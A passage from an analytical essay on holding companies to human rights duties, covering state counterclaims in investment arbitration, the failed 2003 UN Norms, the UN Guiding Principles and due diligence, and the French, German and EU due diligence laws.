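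Disputes under a treaty are harder because the investor relies on the treaty while the state usually relies on its own law. In 2004 a tribunal accepted in principle that it could hear counterclaims by the Czech Republic, but declined to decide them, partly because they rested on general Czech law. The Urbaser tribunal was more flexible. It found an obvious factual link because both sides' claims concerned the same investment in a water concession. It also found a legal link because Argentina had alleged a violation of the human right to water rather than relying only on its own law.

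If a state bases its counterclaim on national law, arbitrators may find the claim too remote from the treaty. A counterclaim based on international law is easier to connect to the treaty, but the state must then find an international duty that binds the company.

### The search for an international duty

Many people in Argentina depend on private companies, including foreign investors, for their water, as Levashova (2020), in *The Right of Access to Water in the Context of Investment Disputes*, observes. Urbaser was a shareholder in one such company, which held a concession to supply water and sewerage in part of the province of Buenos Aires. The emergency measures that Argentina took in its economic crisis of 2001 caused the company heavy losses. According to a summary by the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, Urbaser repeatedly asked for a review of the tariffs, but negotiations failed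 and the province ended the concession in 2006. Urbaser began arbitration. Argentina counterclaimed that the company had invested too little in the network and so violated residents' right to water, as IISD's *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2018) describes. (IISD is the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian research organisation.)

In December 2016 the tribunal rejected the view that companies cannot owe duties under international law. It reasoned that if a treaty gives companies international rights, they can hardly be presumed incapable of having international duties. It then distinguished between a duty to refrain from harm and a duty to provide something. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives no "State, group or person" a right to do anything aimed at destroying the rights it lists. Drawing on this and similar texts, the tribunal accepted that private parties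 must not set out to destroy human rights.

That did not help Argentina, whose counterclaim was about a failure to supply water. The tribunal held that the human right to water obliges the state to ensure supply. The company's duty to lay pipes came from the concession and Argentine law, so Argentina lost the counterclaim. The tribunal also found that Argentina had treated Urbaser unfairly, but it awarded no compensation.

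*Urbaser* is the strongest statement by an investment tribunal that international law can bind a company directly, but its legal basis is weak. The legal scholar Edward Guntrip, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Urbaser v. Argentina*, objects that the texts the tribunal cited do not clearly establish a duty to abstain from destroying rights. The passage in the Universal Declaration is only a rule about how to interpret that non-binding text. The duty is also very narrow, because it covers only acts aimed at destroying rights. It would not cover the mining company that let arsenic run into the river at night, because the company's aim was to save money.

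*Aven v. Costa Rica* shows how little that duty helps a state in an ordinary pollution case. American investors planned the Las Olas resort on Costa Rica's Pacific coast. The authorities stopped the work because of damage to wetlands, and the investors sued. Costa Rica counterclaimed for the restoration of the site, which its expert thought would cost at least $500,000 to $1 million.

The arbitrators agreed with the Urbaser tribunal that investors are not immune from international law, and found this especially convincing on environmental matters. They first wrote that the free trade agreement obliged investors to comply with the host state's environmental measures, but a few paragraphs later they decided that its environmental clauses preserve the state's freedom to regulate and do not themselves impose any affirmative duty on investors. The later view is more convincing, because the clauses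 provide only that nothing in the agreement prevents a state from protecting the environment.

Costa Rica lost the counterclaim on procedural grounds. It had relied on general references to expert reports and did not explain its case properly until its last written argument, when the investors could no longer answer. The arbitrators therefore never decided what the investors would have owed on a properly pleaded counterclaim. The investors also lost their own claims and had to repay Costa Rica about $1.09 million in arbitration costs.

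### Two oil companies that had to pay

Ecuador did much better by relying on national law. Perenco operated two oil blocks in the Ecuadorian Amazon in partnership with Burlington. When oil prices rose, Ecuador imposed a windfall tax that eventually reached 99 percent, and its state oil company later took over the blocks, according to IISD's *Substantial damages awarded to Perenco for FET breach and expropriation* (2019). Each company started its own arbitration, and Ecuador counterclaimed in both for polluted land and neglected equipment.

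IISD's *Ecuador awarded USD41 million in counterclaim against U.S. oil and gas company* (2017) reports that Ecuador asked Burlington for roughly $2.8 billion. Ecuador described the oil blocks as an environmental catastrophe, while Burlington admitted liability for only about $1.09 million. The arbitrators inspected the sites in the Amazon, then assessed dozens of wells and waste pits individually. ICSID's *Decision on Counterclaims* (2017) awarded Ecuador $39,199,373 for environmental damage and $2,577,119.77 for the equipment, a total of about $41.8 million.

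The environmental counterclaim rested on Ecuadorian tort law, which strongly favoured the state. Once Ecuador had shown contamination that could plausibly have come from the oil operations, the tribunal presumed that the operations had caused it, and Burlington had to prove otherwise. But Ecuador received only about 1.5 percent of what it had claimed, partly because the tribunal did not apply the strict clean-up limits for sensitive ecosystems that Ecuador wanted.

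Wolters Kluwer's *Perenco v. Ecuador* explains that the claim against Perenco also rested on Ecuadorian law, which Perenco's contracts required it to obey. The equipment claim relied on those contracts and on a statute requiring companies to return oilfields in good condition. The tribunal appointed an independent expert to measure the pollution. An annex to ICSID's *Award* (2019) estimates the cost of cleaning up most of the sites at about $160 million. It attributes about $86 million of that to Perenco and most of the rest to companies that had worked the blocks earlier.

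The arbitrators also had to account for Burlington's payment, because Ecuador could not recover twice for the same damage. IAReporter's *Ecuador ordered to pay Perenco $449 million (US) for decade-old energy windfall* reports that Perenco owed about $54 million, compared with the $2.5 billion Ecuador had claimed.

These are substantial sums, and states have rarely won comparable amounts from companies in any international forum. But they are not evidence that international law binds companies, because the companies' duties came from Ecuador's own law and contracts. International law provided the tribunal and made its award enforceable in courts abroad, which may matter more to the people living near the wells than the source of the duties.

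### Collecting the money

A state that owes the investor money can collect on a counterclaim by paying less. Oil & Gas Online's *ConocoPhillips And The Republic Of Ecuador Agree To Settlement Of ICSID Award* reports that Burlington's parent settled for $337 million after deducting about $42 million for the counterclaims. Burlington was entitled to recover $24 million of that deduction from a third party, so the counterclaims may have cost it only about $18 million. Perenco likewise won about $449 million, far more than it had to pay, although an annulment committee later reduced the award somewhat.

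A state has more trouble collecting on a counterclaim when the investor's own claim fails, because there is no award to deduct the money from. The investor may be a holding company with few assets. The treaty may also limit what arbitrators can order. Under the agreement in *Aven*, they can award damages or restitution "against a respondent", and the investors argued that this excluded any order against them.

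One advantage of counterclaims over most lawsuits is that the defendant is often the foreign shareholder rather than the local company. Urbaser, for example, only held shares in the water company. Burlington did not operate the oil blocks, and Ecuador relied on a rule that makes everyone responsible for environmental harm liable for all of it. The state still needs such a rule to overcome limited liability, but it does not have to find a foreign court willing to hear the case.

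### Treaties that give investors duties

Many treaties protect only investments that comply with the host state's law. A company that obtained its licence by bribery may therefore lose the treaty's protection, but it does not owe damages under the treaty. A few treaties also oblige investors to obey national law. The investment agreement of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which is in force, does this in Article 9. In *Al-Warraq v. Indonesia* (2014), arbitrators accepted that a state could base a counterclaim on that article, though Indonesia's own counterclaim failed. Such a clause makes a breach of national law a breach of the treaty as well. This helps the state show that the investor owed a duty and that the counterclaim is connected to the investor's claim, but it adds little where national law is weak.

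The treaty that Morocco and Nigeria signed in December 2016 sets its own standards for investors, who must uphold human rights in the host state, follow core labour standards and assess the environmental and social impact of their projects. They can also face civil claims in their home state's courts if their decisions cause significant damage, injury or death in the host state. This would help villagers harmed by a mine, for example, to sue its parent company. But "uphold" is vague and could mean anything from avoiding abuses to paying for a hospital. The treaty had still not entered into force eight years after it was signed.

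The Pan-African Investment Code, drafted by experts working for the African Union, sets out investor duties on human rights, corruption, labour and natural resources, and expressly lets a state bring a counterclaim when an investor breaches them. This provision would settle most arguments about consent, but African governments chose to treat the code as a guide for negotiating treaties, so it is only soft law.

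The African Continental Free Trade Area's investment protocol, which the African Union adopted in February 2023, was drafted as a binding treaty. Its chapter on investors sets out duties on human rights, labour, the environment, indigenous peoples, corruption and tax. The protocol needs 22 ratifications to enter into force and had not reached that number by early 2025. It left the rules on investor-state disputes to a later annex, so it specifies who is bound but does not fully specify who can invoke the duties or which body enforces them.

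In TDM's *Young OGEMID Author Interview*, Guntrip recommends that states also specify which law arbitrators must apply. Most investment treaties have no such clause, and the arbitration rules then direct arbitrators mainly to national law. As a result, arbitrators might never consider a treaty's list of international duties, however well drafted. The draft UN treaty on business and human rights also has a clause on investment agreements, but that clause is directed at states.

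### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to counterclaims is that the investor has to sue first. A company that pollutes a river but has no complaint against the government will never face one. Ecuador could counterclaim only because the companies had sued it for taxing away their profits and taking over their oilfields. A company that expects a large counterclaim may also decide not to sue at all.

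States can partly avoid this problem through contracts. The ICSID Convention allows either a state or an investor to start a case, so a government whose mining contract has a suitable arbitration clause can sue first. ICSID (2026) has published a practical guide to contract cases for both sides. This approach works for mines, oilfields and water concessions, where the company needs the government's agreement, but not for a clothing factory that needs only an ordinary business licence.

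The state can also sue in its own courts, and many governments prefer to. IISD suggests that this preference and doubts about arbitrators' jurisdiction explain why states often criticise an investor's conduct in their defence but rarely counterclaim. A local judgment is useful only if it is sound and the company has assets against which it can be enforced.

Chevron's dispute with Ecuador is an extreme example. Amazon residents won a judgment of about $9.5 billion against Chevron in Ecuador over oil pollution by Texaco, which Chevron had bought. Arbitrators later found that the judgment had been obtained corruptly. IISD's *Chevron to collect over USD 200 million in decade-old arbitration* describes their November 2025 decision, among the year's most prominent awards, that Ecuador owed Chevron that amount, mostly for legal fees. A counterclaim before neutral arbitrators is less vulnerable to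 a challenge alleging corruption.

Another weakness is that victims are not parties to the arbitration, so they cannot start a counterclaim, choose its arguments or stop the government from settling it. Tribunals sometimes accept written submissions from outsiders, but these give nobody a right to compensation. Any money goes to the state, which may have been complicit in the harm. The Perenco tribunal tried to address part of this problem by directing how Ecuador should use the money. A treaty could go further and require the state to put damages into a fund for clean-up and compensation, though victims would still depend on their government to bring the counterclaim.

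Few treaties in force give investors duties. States with strict environmental laws and enough money for long cases may not need to wait for new treaties, since Ecuador recovered about $96 million from two companies under old treaties and its own law. One of them, Perenco, filed its claim in 2008, and the arbitrators did not order it to pay until 2019. For states with weak laws, the duties have to come from the treaty, but the governments that most want such treaties often have the least power to obtain them from the investors' home states.

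## The 2003 UN Norms and the code of conduct before them

Developing countries tried to place duties on foreign companies through the United Nations long before they sought them in investment treaties. In May 1974 the General Assembly, where they had a majority, declared a New International Economic Order, a programme to give poorer states more control over their economies. *Corporations at the United Nations* recounts that one of the programme's twenty principles was that states should regulate and supervise transnational corporations. The UN set up a commission on these companies and began work on a code of conduct in 1977.

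### The code of conduct

Developing countries wanted companies to obey host-state law, share technology and stay out of politics. They had recent reason to fear interference, because in 1970 the American company ITT had offered the CIA money to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Industrial states wanted the code to protect companies too, especially by promising fair treatment and proper compensation when a host state took their property. They also wanted the code to be voluntary, while many developing countries wanted it to be binding. Weissbrodt (2014), in *Human Rights Standards Concerning Transnational Corporations and Other Business Entities*, attributes the stalemate to this disagreement over whether the code should bind.

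In *Codifying Corporate Accountability* (1990), a campaigning article published when agreement seemed close, Collins called the United States the main obstacle and accused it of going back on earlier commitments. American resistance helps explain why the talks stalled, but not why developing countries stopped pressing for a code. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, many of them were competing for foreign capital. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) notes in *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016) that the talks ended in 1993 as states were opening up to foreign investment. By then industrial states were getting the protections they wanted from bilateral investment treaties, so they had little reason to accept a code.

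Only voluntary standards remained, including the OECD's 1976 guidelines and the International Labour Organization's 1977 declaration. In 2000 the UN added the Global Compact, under which companies pledge to follow a short list of principles.

### Who drafted the Norms

The next attempt to bind companies came from experts rather than governments. The Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights consisted of 26 more or less independent specialists who advised the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments. In 1998 it formed a working group of five experts, from Cuba, Senegal, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The American member, the law professor David Weissbrodt, prepared the first draft, and the group revised it after hearing from campaigners, unions, companies and scholars.

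Soon after the text was finished, Weissbrodt and Muria Kruger conceded in *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (2003) that nobody could expect a treaty immediately. They explained that human rights treaties usually begin as soft law, which builds the necessary agreement among states. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, came 18 years before the covenant on economic and social rights. Yet they also called the Norms the first "nonvoluntary" initiative of their kind, a description that caused much of the later trouble.

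### What companies had to do

The United Nations' *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (2003) had 23 paragraphs, and a separate commentary added detail. The Norms' labour provisions prohibited forced labour and the exploitation of children. They also required companies to provide safe workplaces, respect trade unions, and pay enough to give workers and their families an adequate standard of living. The commentary limited the normal working week to 48 hours and allowed light work from the age of 13 if local law did.

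The security provisions prohibited companies from engaging in or benefiting from war crimes, genocide, torture and similar abuses. The ban on benefiting covered more than complicity. An oil company could be in breach if an army's attack on a village made its road safer, even if the company had neither requested nor assisted the attack. Any guards a company used had to observe international human rights standards.

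The Norms required companies to take all necessary steps to make their products safe for consumers. They also prohibited making or selling "harmful or potentially harmful products", which, read literally, would cover kitchen knives, cars and most medicines. On the environment, companies had to follow national law and act in accordance with relevant international agreements and principles. But many of those agreements set targets for states and give a company little idea of what it must do.

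The Norms applied to every business. The drafters feared that if the Norms covered only transnational corporations, large groups would disguise their structure to escape them, and national competitors would undercut the companies that complied. To avoid burdening small local businesses such as corner bakeries, the drafters concentrated enforcement on businesses that had links to a transnational corporation, had more than local effects or were involved in the gravest abuses. Each company also had to write the Norms into its contracts with suppliers. Under the commentary, a company was first to help a supplier that broke the Norms to improve, and to stop dealing with the supplier if it would not.

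The Norms defined a transnational corporation as an economic entity or a cluster of them, whatever their legal form, "whether taken individually or collectively". That definition could have covered the parent of a mining company that poisoned a river. But it did not settle which company in the cluster had to pay, so a court would still have needed a rule for setting aside the parent's limited liability.

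### "Sphere of influence"

The first paragraph of the Norms gave states the primary responsibility for human rights. It then required companies, within their "respective spheres of activity and influence", to promote, respect and protect those rights and secure their fulfilment. These duties require very different amounts of work. A company respects the right to water by not poisoning a river, protects it by stopping others from doing so, and helps to fulfil it by laying pipes. States owe all of these duties, and the sphere of influence was supposed to limit the company's share.

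The phrase "sphere of influence" came from the Global Compact. Weissbrodt and Kruger explained that larger companies generally have more influence and so would have greater responsibilities, while a small company would be responsible mainly to its employees and for its effects on the local community. A very large company might also have to encourage its host government to improve, but they insisted that no company could be asked to replace a government.

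Neither the Norms nor the commentary defined a company's "sphere of activity and influence". Suppose a mining company provides most of the jobs and taxes in a remote province. Its own guards are clearly within its sphere, and so, probably, are police officers whose wages it pays. But the governor also listens to the company, and he appoints the judge who is jailing local protesters after unfair trials. The company may have to secure fair trials if influence means the power to change what happens, but it may have no duty to the protesters if influence means control. The text supports either reading, and the difference could decide a lawsuit.

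### Monitoring and reparation

Companies first had to adopt internal rules that complied with the Norms, report on them periodically and assess their own effects on human rights. The UN and other international and national bodies, "already in existence or yet to be created", would then monitor the companies, taking complaints into account. States were to pass the necessary laws.

Under paragraph 18 of the Norms, companies owed "prompt, effective and adequate reparation", such as compensation, the return of property or rehabilitation, to people harmed by a failure to comply. National courts and international tribunals were to apply the Norms when assessing damages. But the text did not create a tribunal or give existing courts new powers, and a group of experts could not have done so.

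The Sub-Commission could start one procedure itself. Its resolution, *Responsibilities of transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (United Nations, 2003), asked the working group to receive information from anyone about a company's harmful effects. The group would invite the company to comment, then send recommendations to the company, governments and campaigners. The villagers below the mine could therefore have complained to a UN body about the company itself. They might have gained publicity, but the working group could not have made anyone pay them.

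### From approval to rejection

The Sub-Commission approved the Norms without a vote on 13 August 2003 and sent them to the Commission on Human Rights. Amnesty International, Oxfam and many other groups welcomed them, and Amnesty submitted a list of 58 organisations that supported them. Human Rights Watch called them the most comprehensive and authoritative standard on corporate responsibility. Several companies agreed to try them out.

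The main business bodies had objected before the vote. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers later set out their case in about 40 pages. According to a summary by CETIM, a Geneva organisation that campaigns for binding rules on companies, they argued that the Norms undermined human rights and the legitimate interests of business, and that only states have human rights obligations. CETIM criticised the Norms from the opposite side. In its *Draft Norms on Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations* (2004), it and the American Association of Jurists complained that the drafters had left essential matters unresolved.

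On 20 April 2004 the Commission decided, also without a vote, that the Norms contained "useful elements and ideas" but that it had not requested them and that, as a draft, they had no legal standing. It added that the Sub-Commission should not monitor companies under them, which ended the complaints procedure before it could have much effect. The decision's original sponsors included Mexico, Ghana, Ethiopia and South Africa as well as Britain, Australia and Japan, so rich countries' desire to protect their companies does not fully explain it.

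Cuba joined the consensus with reservations. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 56th meeting* (2004) reports that the Cuban delegate objected that a study could be valuable even if nobody had requested it. The International Commission of Jurists' *The important role of the Sub-Commission* (2004) similarly defended the experts' tradition of developing human rights law independently. These are good arguments for letting experts propose rules, but the experts had also begun setting up a procedure to apply them to companies before any government had agreed.

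In 2005 the Commission asked UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan to appoint a special representative on business and human rights. *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations*, an article by David Kinley and Rachel Chambers, records 49 votes in favour of the resolution. The United States and Australia voted against it, as did South Africa, which thought it too weak. Annan chose John Ruggie, a Harvard professor of international affairs who had been one of his senior advisers.

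### Ruggie's critique

Ruggie rejected the Norms in his interim report of February 2006 (United Nations, 2006). He began with their legal status. The drafters had presented the Norms as a restatement of existing international law and also as the first such standard to bind companies. Ruggie argued that these claims could not both be true, because existing law did not bind companies directly, except possibly for certain war crimes and crimes against humanity. In his view, the drafters had taken treaties written for states and simply asserted that many of their provisions now bound companies.

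He also found no principle behind the choice of duties. The drafters accepted that some civil and political rights might not concern companies, but did not explain how to tell which. In some places they gave companies heavier duties than states had accepted, by relying on treaties that many states had not ratified. For example, the preamble lists the UN convention on migrant workers, which an American delegate said in 2004 that only a very small number of states had ratified. In *Comment on FIDH Position Paper by John Ruggie*, a letter to the human rights federation FIDH, Ruggie (2006) called the method "purely ad hoc" and suggested that it reflected the drafters' hunches or policy preferences.

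The sphere of influence alone therefore had to separate the company's duties from the state's, and Ruggie thought it could not do so. He traced the phrase to geopolitics and found nothing like it in case law, apart from fairly direct relationships like that between a principal and an agent. He wrote that the concept might help a company decide where to look for problems, but only after another rule had established the company's duties.

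Ruggie feared that without such a rule, duties would fall on whoever could meet them. A government could leave a clinic unfunded because a nearby mining company could afford to fund it, and the company could stay away from the town to limit its sphere of influence. He was more worried about democracy, since citizens who got their rights from a company would have less influence over their government. According to the trade publisher 3BL Media, he told the UN Human Rights Council that the Norms would mainly "keep lawyers in gainful employment for a generation to come".

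Ruggie accepted in his report that direct duties might be desirable where host governments could not or would not act, and he found no conceptual barrier to states creating them. He nevertheless set the Norms aside and went on to write the UN Guiding Principles, which states endorsed in 2011 and which do not legally bind companies.

### The replies

FIDH argued that the Norms never made companies equal partners with states in protecting human rights. Weissbrodt later made the same case in more detail. The Norms' opening sentence gives states the primary responsibility, and paragraph 19 provides that nothing in the text reduces states' obligations. Weissbrodt also denied that the Norms "privatize" human rights, and cited Kamminga in support.

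Ruggie replied to FIDH that this described what the authors intended, not what would happen. He had the stronger argument, because a clause preserving the state's duty to provide clean water does not specify how much water a company must provide. But his phrase "co-equal duty bearers" was an unfair description of a text that expressly put states first.

Weissbrodt was more persuasive about the value of detail. A manager could find in the Norms what was required on wages, child labour and unions, while the Guiding Principles refer generally to internationally recognised rights. He also warned that it is difficult to rely on states alone when a company operates in several and it is unclear which has jurisdiction.

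Other defenders focused on the flaws of the alternative, voluntary schemes. EarthRights International, an American group that litigates against companies, called the Norms a necessary step in setting standards. It cited weaknesses that Ruggie himself had acknowledged in voluntary schemes, including their tendency to leave out "determined laggards", the companies that cause the most trouble. This is a strong argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show that the Norms were the right ones.

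### Bad drafting or a bad idea

Most of the faults Ruggie found were in the drafting. The Norms could have been a proposal for new law, which would have removed the contradiction about their status. They could also have left out treaties that few states had joined and narrowed the ban on harmful products.

The vague division of duties is harder to blame on drafting alone. It causes no difficulty for prohibitions such as the ban on slavery, but duties to protect and fulfil rights again raise Vázquez's question of how much is enough. The drafters could have answered it one subject at a time, as they did for working hours, but they added a general duty covering all human rights and left the answer to an undefined phrase. This is an argument against giving companies general duties modelled on those of states, but not against giving them specific duties.

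The Norms had no enforcing body because governments were left out of the drafting, and different wording could not have fixed that. Nor would it have satisfied the business organizations, which claimed that only states have human rights obligations and so objected to any direct duty on companies. Better wording might have won over some governments, though the 2005 vote shows only that most wanted to continue working on the subject.

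A short treaty banning slavery, torture and complicity in atrocities would have avoided most of Ruggie's objections. But it would have left out wages, health and clean water, which were much of what the Norms' supporters hoped to gain.

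## The UN Guiding Principles and the laws built on them

After the Norms failed, Ruggie kept their wide range of human rights but dropped the legal duty on companies. His *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) contains 31 principles, each with a commentary. They apply to every state and every business, and an opening clause rules out reading them as creating new obligations under international law.

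### Protect, respect and remedy

States have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies. This indirect obligation already existed under human rights treaties, and a state meets it by taking appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses. In Ruggie's view, international law generally neither required nor forbade home states to regulate what their companies did abroad.

Under the Guiding Principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. They should avoid harming people's rights and address any harm they are involved in, even where the host state does not enforce its own laws. Unlike the Norms, the Principles do not require companies to promote or fulfil rights throughout a "sphere of influence". A mining company need not secure fair trials just because it has influence with the provincial governor, though it should not weaken the courts itself.

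People who suffer harm should have access to a remedy. States must provide effective courts for abuses on their territory and should offer other complaint procedures. Companies should also hear complaints at their own sites, but may not use their own procedures to keep people out of court.

### Why companies have a "responsibility"

Ruggie used "duty" for states because their obligations come from international law, and "responsibility" for companies because in his view that law did not generally bind them. Whether a company is also legally liable depends mostly on national law.

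The responsibility rests on a social norm rather than on law, according to Ruggie's *The Social Construction of the UN Guiding Principles* (2017). A social norm is a shared expectation about how someone in a given position should behave. A company that ignores this one risks protests, lawsuits and the loss of investors. As evidence that the norm exists worldwide, Ruggie cites businesses' acknowledgment of it in their own commitments. He adds that communities in Zambia and the Andes have held Chinese companies to standards the communities had earlier agreed with Western companies. A published commitment shows that a company knows what people expect of it, but is weaker evidence that the company feels bound by that expectation.

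Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect at least the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two main human rights covenants and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work. The Principles use the covenants only as a list of rights that companies can harm, so governments could agree to include all these rights without having ratified both covenants. China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic and social rights, but both could accept the Principles. *Regulating Multinationals* (Ruggie, 2015) argues that a treaty would lose this advantage, because the rights it covered would depend on what each state had ratified.

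Ruggie also prepared much more carefully than the drafters of the Norms had. He held nearly 50 consultations around the world, and ten companies tested the due diligence provisions. The UN Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, welcomed his general framework in 2008 and asked him to work out the details. Many businesses and trade unions supported the result. The major human rights organisations were less enthusiastic because they wanted binding rules, and some campaigners opposed it.

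Backer (2024) quotes Ruggie's recollection that he proposed the verb "endorse" for the resolution, although the UN had never used it for a text that governments had not negotiated. The Council endorsed the Principles unanimously on 16 June 2011. Their lack of legal force made agreement much easier, so the vote is poor evidence that the same governments would have accepted binding rules with the same content.

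Nobody can sue a company for breaching the Principles alone. The closest thing to an enforcement procedure is in the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, whose 2011 version repeats the Principles' text on companies almost word for word. Anyone can complain about a company to a national office in a participating country. The office tries to mediate and publishes a statement, but it cannot order the company to pay.

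### Human rights due diligence, step by step

A company begins with a public policy, approved by its most senior managers, that commits it to respecting human rights. Due diligence then consists of four steps, which the company repeats for as long as it operates. For a company planning a mine, they would work roughly as follows:

1. **Assess the risks.** Before building, the company finds out who might be harmed and consults them. It looks for risks to people, such as arsenic in their water, as well as risks to its own profits. A company with thousands of suppliers can start where serious harm is most likely.
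2. **Act on the findings.** It gives someone the authority and money to strengthen the wall around the waste. If it cannot do everything at once, it starts with the harm that would be most severe or hardest to reverse.
3. **Track the results.** It tests the river and asks the villagers whether the measures are working.
4. **Communicate.** It publishes enough information for outsiders to judge its response. A company with severe risks should report formally.

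If the mine still harms people, the company should help to remedy the harm. Ruggie warned that due diligence may help a company defend itself in court but does not automatically free it from liability. If it did, a company could avoid compensating the villagers by keeping good records of its due diligence.

### Three companies and one river

What a company should do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is only directly linked to it. In the case of the poisoned river, the mining subsidiary released the waste, so it *caused* the harm. It should stop the discharge and provide a remedy, such as cleaning the river and compensating the villagers.

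The parent company released nothing, but it refused to pay for a stronger wall. Under the Principles, a company's activities include its omissions, so the parent arguably *contributed* to the harm. It should pay for the wall, use its control over the subsidiary to end any remaining harm, and share in the remedy. The Principles therefore apply more broadly than the direct duty imagined earlier, which did not cover the parent.

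A cable manufacturer in a third country buys the mine's copper through a smelter. It did nothing to encourage the discharge, but the harm is *directly linked* to its products through its suppliers. It does not have to compensate the villagers, but it should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the conduct of those causing the harm. It could threaten to buy elsewhere, or join with other customers if its own orders are too small to matter. If this fails, it should consider whether to stop buying the copper, and whether stopping would make things worse. If it cannot get copper anywhere else, it may keep buying, but it must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it must accept the consequences of continuing.

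If the manufacturer had demanded more copper while knowing that the waste store was full, it would probably have contributed to the harm and would owe the villagers a remedy. The Principles give no precise test for when a company has contributed, which matters a great deal to banks. In 2017 a group of large investment banks claimed that they had very limited responsibility for what clients did with their loans. Ruggie, a UN working group and many campaigners publicly disagreed.

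### What companies have done

Most large companies still do not carry out the basic steps. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation, assesses 2,000 of the world's most influential companies. Its *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026) found that fewer than 10 percent assess human rights risks in their supply chains. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026) reports that fewer than 7 percent identify, assess and act on these risks. Fewer than 5 percent disclose that they guarantee their own employees a living wage.

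The results are better for the roughly 100 companies in high-risk industries that the World Benchmarking Alliance examines more closely. Its *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* reports that 80 percent of them improved on their previous score. Boards at 75 percent now review human rights strategy, up from 47 percent. But while 87 percent put human rights requirements into their contracts with suppliers, only 39 percent commit to responsible purchasing. A buyer that demands lower prices and faster delivery may be contributing to the forced overtime its contract prohibits.

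These scores depend heavily on what companies publish about their policies and procedures, so they are a poor guide to what happens to people. The mining company Rio Tinto ranked near the top of the 2019 benchmark, but in May 2020 it blew up ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Australia that were sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people.

There is much less evidence about outcomes for affected people. One of the better studies is a randomised trial by the economist Laura Boudreau in Bangladesh, with 29 clothing buyers and 84 of their supplier factories. In half the factories, the buyers enforced a local law requiring safety committees. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, without lowering wages or employment, but badly managed factories did not improve. The trial shows that pressure from buyers can help workers, but it tested enforcement of an existing law, not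 the Guiding Principles.

Binding laws may explain some of the differences between companies. Cole reports that American companies in the high-risk group scored an average of 34.1 out of 100 on due diligence, while those from Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany and France averaged 51.8. An expert at the World Benchmarking Alliance suggests stricter regulation as one possible reason. However, only France and Germany among these five countries have broad due diligence laws, so the comparison cannot establish whether such laws explain the gap.

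### France's vigilance law

France was the first country to make due diligence a general legal duty. Campaigners there had wanted such a law for years, and their case grew stronger in 2013, when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. The law of March 2017 covers companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, including their subsidiaries' staff. Each must publish and carry out a vigilance plan that maps serious risks to human rights, health, safety and the environment in the group and among its regular suppliers. The plan must also include ways to assess suppliers, prevent harm, receive warnings and monitor results.

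A union, campaigning group or other interested party can send the company a formal notice. If the company has not complied after three months, a court can order it to do so and impose a penalty for further delay. Victims can also claim damages, but they must prove that proper vigilance would have prevented their injury. Parliament had also included fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them down because terms such as "human rights" were too vague to define a punishable offence. Ruggie had been concerned about the same vagueness in the Norms.

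The first cases moved slowly. In February 2023 a Paris judge rejected a challenge to TotalEnergies' oil project in Uganda and Tanzania, more than three years after the case began, because the campaigners' demands had changed since their formal notice. That December a court ruled for the first time on whether a plan was adequate. It ordered the postal group La Poste to map its risks more precisely, assess subcontractors on that basis and consult unions about its warning system, but declined to prescribe the specific measures the union wanted. An appeal court upheld the judgment in June 2025.

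A Paris court went further on 25 June 2026, when it ordered TotalEnergies to revise the climate part of its vigilance plan, according to Mongabay's *French court orders TotalEnergies to disclose climate impacts in vigilance plan* (2026). The company must take account of the emissions its customers produce by burning its oil and gas. In *Duty of Vigilance* (TotalEnergies, 2026), the company stressed that the court had not upheld other claims by the campaigners and the City of Paris. La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies is appealing, arguing that the law does not cover consumers' use of its products.

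Both orders concern what a plan must contain. This helps people who want to prevent a harm, because they can go to court before anyone is injured. It helps people already injured less, because they still have to prove what a better plan would have prevented, usually from documents that the company holds.

### Germany's supply-chain law

Germany relies on a regulator instead of lawsuits. Its supply-chain law took effect in 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in the country and in 2024 for those with at least 1,000. These companies must carry out due diligence on their own operations and direct suppliers, but on indirect suppliers only when they have specific indications of a possible abuse. This limits the law's reach because many of the worst abuses happen further down the chain, on farms and in mines and small workshops.

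The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control can inspect companies, order them to act, and fine the largest up to 2 percent of their annual turnover. Affected people can complain to the office, which must investigate well-supported complaints, but a breach of the law does not itself entitle them to damages. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill that would abolish companies' duty to report under the law and limit fines to serious breaches.

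### The EU directive before and after the cuts

The European Union's 2024 due diligence directive combined the French and German approaches. It required every member state to set up a regulator that could fine companies, and to let victims claim damages for deliberate or negligent breaches. Before any company had to comply, EU governments and the European Parliament cut the directive back through the Omnibus I package. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the amendments took effect on 18 March 2026. The table draws on summaries by Clifford Chance (*Omnibus I*, 2026), the European Parliament (*Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*) and JD Supra (*EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*).

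| | 2024 directive | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | No more than 3% of worldwide turnover |
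| Victims' claims for damages | Common EU rules | Mainly national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | By July 2029 |

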